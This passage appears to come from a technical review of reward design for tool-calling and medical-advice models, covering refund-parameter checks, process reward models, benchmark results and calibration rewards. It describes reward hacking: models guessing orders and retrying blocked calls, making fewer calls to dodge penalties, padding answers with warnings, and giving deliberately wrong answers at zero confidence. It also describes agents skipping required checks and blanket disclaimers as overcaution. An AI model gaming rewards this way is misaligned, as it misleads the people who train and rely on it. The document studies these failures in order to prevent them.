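Well-known facts make the result harder to interpret. If a page claims that a common, safe combination of medicines is deadly, a careful model should point out the conflict with other sources before it gives any advice. *FaithMed* has a criterion that requires the model to name a discrepancy between passages when it notices one. Scoring only whether the answer flips would count this caution as a failure. Testers can avoid the problem by using facts no model could have learned in advance, such as the properties of two invented medicines or the contents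 of a made-up order record.

These tests measure a tendency over many runs. They can show that model B usually ignores warnings, but they can't prove that it ignored the evidence in a particular conversation. Testing three versions of the page 50 times each takes 150 runs for a single question, so a developer would probably use these tests to audit a sample of tasks, while basing the reward on retrieval, support and order.

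Ordinary outcome reward can also teach a model to base its answers on the evidence it retrieves. If the right answer to many training tasks depends on the retrieved page, and the page varies from task to task, a model that ignores the page will often be wrong. For example, if the tasks ask whether two invented medicines are safe to combine, and half the combinations are dangerous, a model that answers from habit will be right only half the time. But the model may learn to believe whatever it reads, so the tasks also need unreliable pages that it must notice to answer correctly.

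## Checking parameters before a tool call

A model that misreads a clinical reference can reread it before answering, but a refund tool may send the money as soon as the model calls it, so the values in the call have to be right the first time. Checking the parameters can mean four separate checks, and a call that passes three of them can still be wrong.

### Four checks on one refund

Suppose the model calls the refund tool with order number 1042, an amount of $79 and the customer's original card.

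| Check | Question about the call | Example of a failure | What can do the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Does every slot hold a value of the right type? | The order number is missing | A program |
| Source | Did each value come from the customer or a tool result? | The model made up the order number | A program for copied values, a judge for choices and conversions |
| State | Do the shop's records allow this refund now? | Another employee has already refunded the order | A program inside the tool |
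| Authorisation | Did the customer ask for this, and may the model do it? | The customer wanted a replacement | A program for recorded approvals and limits, a judge for free text |

A program checks the form of a call by comparing it with the tool's schema, which lists the parameters, their types and sometimes their permitted values. In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) used such a program to remove training examples whose calls could not be parsed or did not fit the schema.

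Checking a call against the tool's schema is exact, but it misses most of the mistakes models make. For the FC-RewardBench benchmark in *ToolRM*, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) collected 1,500 wrong calls from a pool of 25 models. Only 124 (8 percent) fall into the categories this check reliably catches: a missing required parameter, a value of the wrong type, an unknown parameter or an unreadable format. The largest category, with 650 calls, is a wrong parameter value.

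A program can check a parameter's source by searching the earlier messages and tool results for its value. This catches an invented order number but has trouble with values that the model has to work out. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' examples, a user gives a height of 5 feet 10 inches and the tool requires inches. Neither the correct value, 70, nor the 68 that the model entered appears in the conversation, so a program that looks only for copied values would reject both.

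The search would also pass the guess in the headphones case, because the newer order's number comes from a tool result. To catch the guess, the developer has to require proof for the choice, such as an opened order that contains the item the customer described. The validate-before-call automaton described earlier can then check that the proof came before the refund.

The state check belongs inside the refund tool because the records can change between the model's check and its call. If the model checks the order at 10:00 and an employee refunds it at 10:01, a refund at 10:02 would pay the customer twice. The tool can prevent this by reading the order's status and issuing the refund as one database operation that nothing else can interrupt.

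Authorisation is easiest to enforce when the customer approves a specific action. The shop's software can show a button with the order, amount and destination, and the tool can reject any call that doesn't match what she approved. If she writes only "please sort this out", a judge or the model has to decide whether she has agreed to a refund.

### Enforcing a check in code or rewarding it

If a shop handles 10,000 refunds a month and its model skips the check in 5 percent of them, 500 refunds go out unchecked. Training might reduce the rate to 0.5 percent, but 50 refunds would still go out unchecked. If the refund tool rejects every call without a recorded check, none do. A developer should therefore enforce in code any requirement that a program can check reliably, and use rewards to train the model on the others.

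Code can confirm that the model opened the order, but a judge may have to decide whether the item matches the customer's description. This judgement is too uncertain to control whether refunds go through, but it can still be a useful training signal, because occasional errors in a reward do less harm than wrongly refusing customers a refund.

Enforcement also changes what the model learns. Suppose only one of a customer's two orders is still within the return period, and the tool rejects refunds for the other. A model can skip the check, try one order, and try the other if the tool refuses. It ends with the same refund as a model that checks first, so a reward based only on the final result is the same for both. If each blocked call lowers the reward by 0.2 and the first guess is wrong half the time, guessing earns an average of 0.9 and checking earns 1.

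Trial and error fails when both orders are eligible for a refund, because the tool will accept the first guess even if the customer meant the other one. The developer can make the tool also require a recorded check, and penalize the model for calling it without one. The requirement prevents unchecked refunds, and the penalty teaches the model not to waste a turn attempting them.

### ToolPRM: a label for every value

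Most process reward models for tools score a whole call. In *ToolPRM*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained one that scores the decisions inside the call. They had two small models write calls for requests in public datasets, and replaced function and parameter names with random strings so that the models had to use the tool descriptions. A program then compared each part of the output with the accepted answers and marked it correct only if it matched one exactly.

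For example, if a customer asks for a $79 refund on order 1042 and the model drafts a refund of $79 on order 1041, the labels are:

| Part of the output | Label |
|---|---|
| Function name: refund | Right |
| Order number: 1041 | Wrong |
| Amount: $79 | Right |
| All parameters finished | Wrong |
| This call finished | Wrong |
| Whole response finished | Wrong |

The labels overlap, since one wrong order number makes the last three wrong as well. Lin and colleagues report that this overlap helped the scorer generalize.

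They describe writing a call as movement between five states. The model starts with the request and the list of functions (state 0), chooses a function (state 1), chooses a parameter (state 2) and fills in its value (state 3). It repeats states 2 and 3 for each further parameter, returns to state 1 if it needs another call, and stops when the response is complete (state 4).

At run time, ToolPRM guides a beam search through these states. The search keeps $N$ partial calls and has the model propose $M$ ways to continue each. ToolPRM scores all $N \times M$ continuations, and the search keeps the best $N$. With $N = 2$ and $M = 8$, ToolPRM scores 16 continuations at every step and the search drops 14. The search would probably drop a draft containing order 1041 at this point, before the model proposes an amount.

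The search works best when it tries many options and keeps few. On ToolAlpaca, a benchmark of simulated tools, raising $M$ with $N$ fixed at 4 generally improved the results. Raising $N$ with $M$ fixed at 4 helped less and sometimes made them worse. Lin and colleagues explain that later parameters can't repair a wrong value in a call, whereas a later step in a mathematical solution can correct an earlier one. Keeping a wrong draft therefore wastes computation and may give the scorer another chance to rank it above a correct one.

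ToolPRM judged 99.11 percent of steps correctly, compared with 98.39 percent for an outcome model trained only on the label for the whole response. About 86 percent of the step labels are positive in both the training and test data, so a scorer that approved every step would be right about 86 percent of the time. The two models also make different kinds of judgement, because the outcome model's only "step" is the finished response.

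ToolPRM correctly judged 99.38 percent of 66,049 finished test responses. It made about 410 errors, compared with about 1,060 for the outcome model. A third model, trained without the labels for individual parameter values, made about 620, so those labels seem to help ToolPRM judge the whole call. All the test responses came from the same datasets as the training responses, so ToolPRM would probably make more mistakes on unfamiliar tools.

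The calls themselves improved less. The table gives three models' results on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark of tool calls, and their scores for parameter values on ToolAlpaca. The ToolAlpaca figure is an F1 score, which falls when the model leaves out a correct value or adds a wrong one.

| Model size (parameters) | BFCL accuracy, no search (%) | BFCL accuracy, ToolPRM search (%) | ToolAlpaca values, no search (F1) | ToolAlpaca values, ToolPRM search (F1) |
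|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 82.8 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 63.2 |
| 3 billion | 86.9 | 88.9 | 62.8 | 63.1 |
| 7 billion | 88.7 | 89.5 | 64.6 | 65.3 |

The smallest model gained the most on both measures. Simpler methods sometimes did better on parameter values. Sampling several complete calls and selecting one with the outcome model gave the largest model an F1 of 67.7, and a majority vote gave the smallest model 63.6.

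ToolPRM doesn't change the weights of the model that writes the calls, so without the search the model would make the same mistakes. The labels also cover only whether a value is right, so if the model guesses order 1042 and the answer key has 1042, the guess is marked right. A developer who wants the model to open the order first has to score that action separately.

### Partial credit, and values attached to the wrong tool

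In reinforcement learning, the simplest reward for a call is 1 if it matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. Early in training, a model may get every attempt at a difficult call wrong, so the rewards don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. *ToolRL* (Qian et al., 2025) therefore gives partial credit by adding separate scores for the tool name, the parameter names and the parameter values.

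Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, object that correct values mean nothing if they go to the wrong tool. Their own reward has a gate: a call to the wrong tool scores 0, and otherwise the score is

$$s = 0.4 + 0.3\,[\text{parameter names match}] + 0.3\,[\text{names and values match}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. The value term counts only if every value is right.

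Suppose again that the customer wants a $79 refund on order 1042, and that the shop also has a store-credit tool that takes the same two parameters. The table compares the gated score with an additive score that uses the same weights without the gate. ToolRL's formula uses a different scale.

| Call | Additive score | Gated score |
|---|---|---|
| Refund, order 1042, $79 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Refund, order 1041, $79 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
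| Store credit, order 1042, $79 | 0 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 0 |
| Refund, order 1042, no amount | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The additive score ranks store credit above a refund with no amount. This ranking is bad because the refund tool would reject the incomplete call, while the store credit would go through and the customer would not get her money back. If a GRPO group has two attempts of each kind, the additive rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The store credit calls get an advantage of +1 and the incomplete refunds get −1, so training makes the wrong tool more likely. The gate reverses these advantages.

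Liu and colleagues argue this from the form of the reward and do not count how often it happens. They also tested the effect on a 7-billion-parameter model. On API-Bank, a benchmark of tool-use dialogues, the model reached an overall accuracy of 72.2 percent with their gated reward, 65.3 percent with ToolRL's reward and the rest of the training unchanged, and 64.8 percent with an all-or-nothing reward. The gated and ToolRL rewards also differ in scale and in how they match values, so the gate may not account for the whole gap.

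Partial credit can help even without a gate. Liu and colleagues' method also selects training examples of suitable difficulty. When they removed this selection, training with ToolRL's partial-credit reward reached 64.3 percent, compared with 60.5 percent for the all-or-nothing reward.

A reward can also give credit for including the right parameters regardless of their values. One version that Liu and colleagues trained for comparison drops the value term, so its highest score is 0.7. Refunds of orders 1042 and 1041 would both get that score, so training would not favor the order the customer named.

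Liu and colleagues' reward also fails to penalize extra calls, because it scores the best match to each reference call and ignores the rest. If the model refunds both of the customer's orders when only one refund was requested, it still scores 1.0. Li and colleagues use a stricter rule to label calls for their scorer. An output with the wrong number of calls, or with the same call twice, gets 0. Otherwise, each call must name the right tool, and its score is the share of parameters whose values match. A refund with the right order number but the wrong amount would score 0.5.

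All these rewards compare the call with a reference, so an unchecked guess that matches the reference earns the full reward. A developer can add a separate reward term for checking the parameters or, as with the invented medicines, build training tasks in which guesses often fail.

### A correct call before a wrong answer

A reference call is hard to write for an agent that chooses several calls itself, because many sequences can lead to the answer. Developers often use outcome reward instead, which can penalize a good call for a later mistake. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, give the example of a question about the paternal grandfather of Charles Bretagne Marie de La Trémoille, a French nobleman. The model sensibly searches for his father first and finds the name, but then gives that name as the answer. Outcome reward penalizes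 the whole attempt, including the search.

Their Tool-call Reward Model (TRM) scores each call separately. To build its training data, they had DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, answer questions with a search tool and then review its own complete trajectories. It gave every call two yes-or-no marks:

- Necessity: the call made substantive progress towards finishing the task.
- Quality: the model used the tool correctly, with reasonable parameters.

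The label is the product of the two marks, so a call needs both. A 3-billion-parameter version learned from 10,000 labelled trajectories to predict this label after reading the tool's output.

During reinforcement learning, Ma and colleagues applied the TRM's score at the end of each call and the outcome reward at the end of the answer. They weighted the call scores at 0.01 in GRPO and 0.05 in proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO derives. On seven sets of search questions and five sets of mathematics problems, adding the TRM's scores raised average accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points over outcome reward alone, depending on the model and the algorithm.

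When GRPO normalized all the call scores in a group together, the model started to avoid penalties by making fewer calls. Ma and colleagues therefore compared each call's score only with the scores of calls at the same position in the group's other attempts. In their comparison, this raised accuracy from 41.2 to 42.5 percent.

Training needed both marks, quality and necessity. Training on quality alone gave the lowest accuracy, probably because the model made too many calls and filled its context with irrelevant results. When trained on necessity alone, the model made fewer calls, but their quality may have suffered.

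The necessity mark measures progress, so a required check that only confirms what the model already knows could score 0 overall, even if the model performed it carefully. A developer could avoid this by telling the labeller which checks the shop requires and counting them as necessary.

### Which wrong calls scorers miss

FC-RewardBench tests whether a scorer can recognize a correct tool call. Each of its 1,500 items contains a user's request, a list of tools, the correct call and one incorrect call from a real model. Many of the mistakes are small, such as entering 5 players for a game when the user asked for 6. A scorer passes an item if it ranks the correct call higher.

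Agarwal and colleagues tested six large language models as judges, and all six chose correctly more than 80 percent of the time. Most of the reward models trained on general conversation did worse. The best results came from the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of ToolRM, a family of reward models that Agarwal and colleagues trained on pairs of right and wrong calls. Scorers that did better on the benchmark also tended to be more useful for choosing among 32 sampled calls, with an average correlation of 0.84.

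Agarwal and colleagues don't break down the benchmark results by type of error, but they do count the errors that remain after the largest ToolRM has chosen from 32 calls. The calls came from a model with 1.7 billion parameters:

| Error | Errors without ToolRM | Errors with ToolRM |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter value | 321 | 231 |
| Call made when no tool fits | 185 | 210 |
| Malformed output | 86 | 34 |
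| Wrong function name | 62 | 39 |
| Missing optional parameter | 36 | 26 |
| Wrong parameter type | 31 | 24 |
| Wrong number of calls | 21 | 9 |
| Total | 742 | 573 |

ToolRM was best at removing malformed outputs, many of which a program could have rejected. Errors in parameter values fell by 28 percent but were still the most common kind. Calls made when no tool fits became more common, and Agarwal and colleagues infer that ToolRM favours making a call. This may be partly because only 10,000 of its 180,000 training examples covered cases where the system lacked the information to respond.

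Li and colleagues consider the wrong calls in FC-RewardBench too easy for strong scorers, and note that it covers only single-turn requests. They built a harder test from the mistakes of seven stronger models and included multi-turn conversations. A judge got credit for a pair only if it picked the correct call in both orders, so random choices would score about 25 percent. The best large model they tried as a judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, was right on 64 percent of all pairs and 41 percent of the multi-turn ones. Their own 4-billion-parameter scorer reached 72 percent overall and 52 percent on multi-turn pairs.

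Another benchmark tests scorers on steps from longer tasks. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ToolPRMBench*, collected 984 decision points from four existing benchmarks. Each has the history so far, a right action and a plausible wrong one. For some items, they followed a correct trajectory and had a model propose a different action at one step. For others, they let the model run freely, kept the failures, and had a language model find the first wrong step and correct it. These are some of the results, as the percentage of items on which the scorer chose the right action:

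| Scorer | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1 | 86.7 | 40.8 | 75.3 | 73.2 |
| Math-Shepherd, trained on mathematics | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
| Tool scorer trained with GRPO | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

On the BFCL items, the three general models chose the right action less than half the time. In one item that involves checking the state of the system, a user wants to copy files into a backup folder, but the copy tool works only within the current folder. The wrong action calls the tool immediately with full file paths, while the right one first changes to the correct folder. If many of the items are like this, the judges may prefer an action that seems to carry out the request immediately to one that prepares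 for it.

But the low scores are hard to reconcile with how the benchmark was made, because GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were two of the three models that voted on whether the supposedly right action was better. All three general models in the table also date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The tool scorer in the last row, which is unrelated to Lin and colleagues' ToolPRM, was trained on other items from the BFCL and ToolSandbox parts. It did worse than all three general models on GTA and ToolTalk, which it was not trained on. Its higher average therefore comes entirely from BFCL, and a developer whose tools were not in its training data might be better off with a general judge.

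When the researchers used different scorers to choose among eight sampled actions, those below 50 percent on the benchmark often made the agent perform worse than it did without one.

### Right results without the required checks

The benchmarks for scorers compare one action with another. To check whether an agent followed a procedure, an evaluator has to examine everything the agent did before the final call. SOPBench, which Zekun Li and colleagues released in 2025, does this for standard operating procedures in seven areas of customer service. An agent may have to verify a customer's identity and confirm that the account is eligible before changing anything.

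The procedures are written as code, and the agent gets a plain-language description of them. The evaluation program uses the code to determine which checks each action depends on. It then tests whether the agent made those checks, followed the rules, and left the database in the right state. In some cases, a condition fails and the agent has to decline the request.

Scoring the database and the procedure separately lets an evaluator count the successful runs that skipped a required check, like those in the healthcare and customer-service evaluations described at the start.

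Such a test depends on an accurate list of required checks. If the system has already verified the customer at login, a rule requiring a second verification will fail an agent that sensibly skips it. The evaluator also has to look at the result of each check, because an agent can look up the customer's identity, find that it doesn't match, and continue anyway.

### When a value is missing

If the customer hasn't given an order number, the model can look for it, ask her, or guess. It should normally look first, since opening two orders is quick and doesn't bother her. If one contains headphones and the other a kettle, the model doesn't need to ask. If both contain headphones, it has to choose between asking and guessing.

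Let a correct refund be worth 1, a refund of the wrong order cost $L$, and a question cost $c$ because the customer has to wait and reply. If a guess is right with probability $p$ and she always answers correctly, the two choices are worth

$$\text{guess} = p - (1-p)L, \qquad \text{ask} = 1 - c$$

so asking is better when

$$c < (1-p)(1+L)$$

If the model's guess is right 95 percent of the time and asking a question carries a penalty of 0.1, asking is better only if $L$, the added penalty for a wrong call, is greater than 1. If two orders are equally likely, asking is better even when a wrong refund has no penalty beyond the missed success, because the 0.1 penalty for asking is less than the 0.5 expected loss from guessing. The same model should therefore ask before an irreversible payment and guess when a mistake is easy to undo, such as sorting a list by the wrong date.

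Training often assigns the wrong values to these outcomes. An outcome reward that gives 1 for the right refund and 0 for anything else sets $L$ to 0, which allows too much guessing. If the training environment has no simulated customer to answer, a question ends the attempt and earns nothing, so even a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns more on average. Liu and colleagues' training could encourage guessing too. It uses only examples that call for a tool and gives a fixed penalty when the required call is missing, so the model never practices holding back when it should.

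A scorer with the same bias could make this worse. The right answer in every FC-RewardBench item is a call, so a high score there doesn't show that a scorer would rate a question above a call when a value is missing. ToolRM selected extra calls when no tool fitted, which suggests that some scorers wouldn't.

Rewarding the model for asking questions can produce the opposite fault, where it asks unnecessary ones. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for the right refund and 0.1 for every clarifying question. A customer writes, "Please refund order 1042 to my card." The model gets 1 if it issues the refund immediately, but 1.3 if it first asks for the order number, the card and the reason. The customer has already given the first two, and the refund doesn't depend on the third.

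To avoid rewarding needless questions, the developer can reward a question only if the missing value affects the call and neither the conversation nor the tools can supply it. A program can apply most of this rule if the developer creates the training tasks in pairs. For example, one version of a refund request includes the order number, while the other omits it and gives the customer two identical orders. The model earns credit for asking which order to refund in the second version and receives a small penalty for asking in the first. If shop policy requires the model to read the order number back before every refund, the developer should exempt that question from the penalty.

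## Stating limitations in high-risk advice

A refund tool can reject a bad call, but medical advice has no similar check before someone follows it. The parent in the fever-medicine case measures out the dose herself, so if the model lacks a fact that affects the dose, its answer has to include that limitation.

### What makes a limitation useful

A model states a limitation usefully when it tells the person, before they act, what it doesn't know about their case, how that could change the advice, and what to do about it. Suppose two answers give a parent the same correct dose for her child's weight. One ends, "I'm an AI, not a doctor. Please consult a healthcare professional." The other begins, "Has she had any other cold or fever medicine today? Many contain the same ingredient, so a full dose on top could be too much. Check the label, and if the ingredient matches, call a pharmacist before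 giving her this one."

| Part | Stock disclaimer | Useful limitation |
|---|---|---|
| What is unknown | Nothing about this child | Whether she has already had the same ingredient |
| How it could change the advice | Not stated | A full dose could be too much |
| What to do | Consult a professional | Check the label, and call a pharmacist if it matches |
| Position | After the dose | Before the dose |

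The stock disclaimer would fit just as well under an answer about a sprained ankle, so it gives the parent no reason to doubt this particular dose. A judge can answer yes or no for each row, but only if it sees the whole conversation. For example, the question about other medicines is unnecessary if the parent has already written that the child has had no other medicine today.

An answer can also contradict its own warning. *MedPRESS* (2026) tests models with patients who pressure them to endorse unsafe beliefs. Many of the unsafe answers mentioned a risk or recommended professional care, but then gave conditional permission, dosing advice or reassurance that care could wait. A grader therefore has to check that the final advice agrees with the stated limitation.

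### How often models give disclaimers

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) reports that the share of answers with an explicit disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model tested, to 0.97 percent for 2025 models. Each model answered 500 common patient questions three times. Statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" counted as disclaimers, but suggestions to see a doctor did not. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a disclaimer in 80.7 percent of its answers on mental health and 0.3 percent of those on medication safety and drug interactions, the category the fever-medicine question belongs to.

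Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, tested 41 models, many of them newer, on 19 mental health cases. A judge found that 85 percent of 35,055 responses recommended consulting a professional, while 11 percent included a disclaimer about being an AI or not being qualified. Twenty-one models gave that disclaimer in less than 2 percent of their responses, while Qwen 3.5 Plus gave it in 91 percent. The 85 percent may be too high, because on a validation sample the judge found a recommendation in 85 percent of responses and human coders in 74 percent.

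Answers with few disclaimers can still be cautious. In the same study, 541 responses about generalized anxiety mentioned a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative that can cause dependence. All but two warned about dependence, set a time limit or said the drug was not a first choice. These statements are much closer to a useful limitation than "I'm not a doctor", but a count of disclaimers doesn't include them.

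Neither study observed what readers did. Sharma and colleagues argue that without disclaimers people may mistake fluent output for a clinician's advice, but they measured only the output. Flathers and colleagues suggest that someone who skims a mixed answer may notice only the part that recommends a treatment. If so, a warning at the end would have little effect, but testing this would require having people read the answers and then make a decision.

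### Deciding which advice is high-risk

A developer can list the high-risk topics in advance, have a separate program screen each conversation, or leave the decision to the model. The simplest screen checks the wording of the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) lists categories of language that it treats as signs of medical risk, though not as evidence that the advice is wrong. They include doses, instructions to start or stop a treatment, contraindications, advice about urgency, and drugs such as insulin. A screen like this would flag the fever medicine, but it would also flag the dose of an ordinary vitamin tablet. It can't detect a child's liver disease if the parent hasn't mentioned it.

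Missing facts often make it impossible to classify a conversation as high or low risk. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) uses conversations about emergency referral from HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. For 453 of them, one category had the most support among physicians. Of these, 139 were emergencies, 134 were not, and 180 (about 40 percent) depended on facts that the user hadn't given. Another 29 had no single leading category. When facts are missing, HealthBench allows the model either to ask for them or to explain what to do under each possibility.

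Models also respond to clues about who is asking. Flathers and colleagues wrote each case in three styles, as a clinician's notes, a caregiver's description and a patient's message. The models recommended a professional in 95 percent of responses to the caregiver and patient versions, and in 66 percent of responses to the clinician version. The difference is sensible if the user is a clinician, but the models could infer that only from the style of the message.

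Too little caution can lead to a double dose, while too much can waste a doctor's time, teach people to skip warnings, or keep useful information from them. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked what it would recommend, the model named the drug in 92 percent of responses to clinicians but 18 percent of responses to patients. When asked specifically about medication, it recommended the drug in 79 percent of responses to patients and advised against it in none.

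### When it pays to disclaim everywhere

Suppose that one question in ten is high-risk. Omitting the limitation from a high-risk answer costs 1, and adding a needless one to a low-risk answer costs $d$:

| | High-risk question (10%) | Low-risk question (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model states a limitation | 0 | $-d$ |
| Model leaves it out | −1 | 0 |

If the developer penalizes only omissions, $d$ is 0. A model that adds a limitation to every answer then has the lowest possible average penalty, 0, and so does as well as a model that recognizes high-risk questions perfectly.

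A real model sometimes omits a needed limitation and sometimes states an unnecessary one. Suppose a selective model states the limitation for 90 percent of high-risk questions and 10 percent of low-risk ones. Its average penalty is $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 \times d$, or $0.01 + 0.09d$, compared with $0.9d$ for always stating a limitation and 0.1 for never stating one.

| Cost of a needless limitation ($d$) | Always | Selective | Never | Best policy |
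|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.100 | Always |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.015 | 0.100 | Selective |
| 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.055 | 0.100 | Selective |
| 2 | 1.800 | 0.190 | 0.100 | Never |

The best policy changes from "always" to "selective" at $d \approx 0.012$, where $0.9d = 0.01 + 0.09d$, and from "selective" to "never" at $d = 1$. So even a small penalty for needless limitations makes it worthwhile to be selective, provided the model can tell the questions apart reasonably well. If it can't tell them apart at all, the best policy changes directly from "always" to "never" at $d = 1/9$.

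For a single question with probability $p$ of being high-risk, stating the limitation has an expected cost of $(1-p)d$ and leaving it out costs $p$. The model should state it when

$$p > \frac{d}{1+d}$$

With $d = 0.25$, for example, it should do so whenever the chance of high risk is above 20 percent.

The penalties work only if the grader treats a stock disclaimer on a high-risk question as a failure to state limitations. Otherwise the model can avoid the larger penalty with one memorized sentence.

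Penalizing needless disclaimers won't by itself make answers more informative. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 60 low-risk medical questions in 4,320 wordings, in English and Chinese. On a scale where 1 is best and 5 is worst, every model averaged about 1.00 for excessive disclaimers, but the averages for leaving out substance, such as risk boundaries and next steps, ranged from 2.2 to 2.9. The models left out more when the question used less medical vocabulary, so the people who probably most needed a clear limitation were less likely to get one.

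### What physicians' rubrics reward

HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own physician-written rubric for the final reply. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe seven themes, including emergency referral, seeking context and responding under uncertainty. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the score is

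$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria met}}{\text{sum of the positive points available}}$$

with anything below 0 raised to 0.

In one example, a user is treating a patient with hemophilia, a disorder that prevents normal clotting. The patient keeps bleeding into a joint and his blood pressure is falling. The rubric includes these criteria:

- Tells the user to call for emergency help within the first one or two sentences: +10.
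- Fails to tell the user to call for emergency help: −10.
- Mentions giving fluids: +7.
- Recommends replacing the missing clotting factor, with a specific dose: +8.

The answer mentioned fluids but gave no specific dose and did not tell the user to call for help. It earned 7 − 10 = −3 of 25 points, which becomes a score of 0. The rubric rewards both the content of the warning and its position. If the answer had ended by telling the user to call for help, it would have avoided the deduction and scored 7/25, or 0.28. If it had started with that advice, it would have scored 17/25, or 0.68.

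Vaguer criteria can reward a stock disclaimer. In another example, a user demands the cause of a headache and refuses to give any more information. The two criteria shown, worth 5 points each, require appropriate hedging and a recommendation to seek professional advice. The reply earned full marks for saying it could not diagnose from limited information and for recommending a professional. Neither criterion requires the model to say which symptoms would make a headache urgent.

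Physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, a reply and one criterion. Most cases had two physician graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases overall, including 30.0 percent of those about seeking context, 25.8 percent about emergency referral and 19.2 percent about hedging. GPT-4.1, the benchmark's judge, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Its macro F1 score, which averages performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts, was 0.709.

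Physicians disagreed on 28.0 percent of cases in which the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, compared with 13.4 percent of cases in which medical knowledge itself was uncertain and 13.2 percent of cases without uncertainty. Stating limitations matters most when information is missing, which is also when the reward is likely to be noisiest. A developer who writes the training conversations can reduce this noise by deciding in advance which fact is missing and naming it in the criterion. The gain may be small, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

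HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark, has 525 cases from clinicians' conversations. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that this benchmark adjusts its score for the length of the reply. Without this adjustment, a model could raise its score by adding warnings to meet more criteria.

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 equally weighted yes-or-no criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese cases, so missing a danger sign lowers the score no more than missing a minor detail. Eleven models met between 39.6 and 52.1 percent of the criteria, while physicians who answered a sample of the cases met 34 percent. Different graders scored the models and the physicians, but the result suggests that a reward for covering every criterion could push a model to write more than a physician would.

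Scores have risen, though most figures come from developers testing their own systems. On the 1,000 conversations in HealthBench Hard, Ravichandran and colleagues report scores of 0.46 for GPT-5 and 0.68 for their own company's assistant, which searches medical sources. *MDIA* (2026) lists 0.590 as OpenAI's best published result on HealthBench Professional.

*Cura 1T* (2026) reports 0.662 on HealthBench Professional, up from 0.503 for the model it started from, and 0.368 on HealthBench Hard, up from 0.222. Most of that model's failures were omissions, so the developers trained it on examples that supplied the missing points. They discarded their first attempt, which raised the average score on both tests but made some answers much worse. They then removed boilerplate from the examples and shortened the training, which improved the scores further.

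OpenAI also compared several models with physicians in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). The physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but without AI, and a separate panel compared their answers with the models'. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant missed danger signs or referrals less often than the physicians did, and less often failed to ask for needed context. These measures are more relevant to stated limitations than an overall benchmark score, which can rise because the model has improved at something else.

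### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Another way to make a model express uncertainty is to have it state the probability that its answer is right, and to score that probability. Let $a$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $q$ be the stated probability. The Brier score is $(q - a)^2$, and lower is better.

Suppose the answer has a true probability $p$ of being right. With probability $p$ the Brier score is $(1-q)^2$, and otherwise it is $q^2$, so the expected score is

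$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The model controls only $q$, and the expression is smallest when $q = p$. Reporting the true probability is therefore the best policy.

Used alone, this score has a loophole. A model can give an answer that it knows to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a reward for correctness:

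$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

The expected reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$, where $p$ is the model's chance of being right and $q$ is the confidence it reports. Reporting $q = p$ is still best and earns $p^2$ on average, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With a 70 percent chance of being right, it expects 0.49 if it reports 70 percent and 0.40 if it claims certainty. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0.

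The logarithmic score also favours honesty, but it cannot replace the Brier score here. Its penalty for confident mistakes grows without limit, and an honest answer with a 50 percent chance of being right has an expected reward of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$. The deliberately wrong answer still earns 0, so the model would earn more by giving it.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy:

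| Training | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets (%) | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

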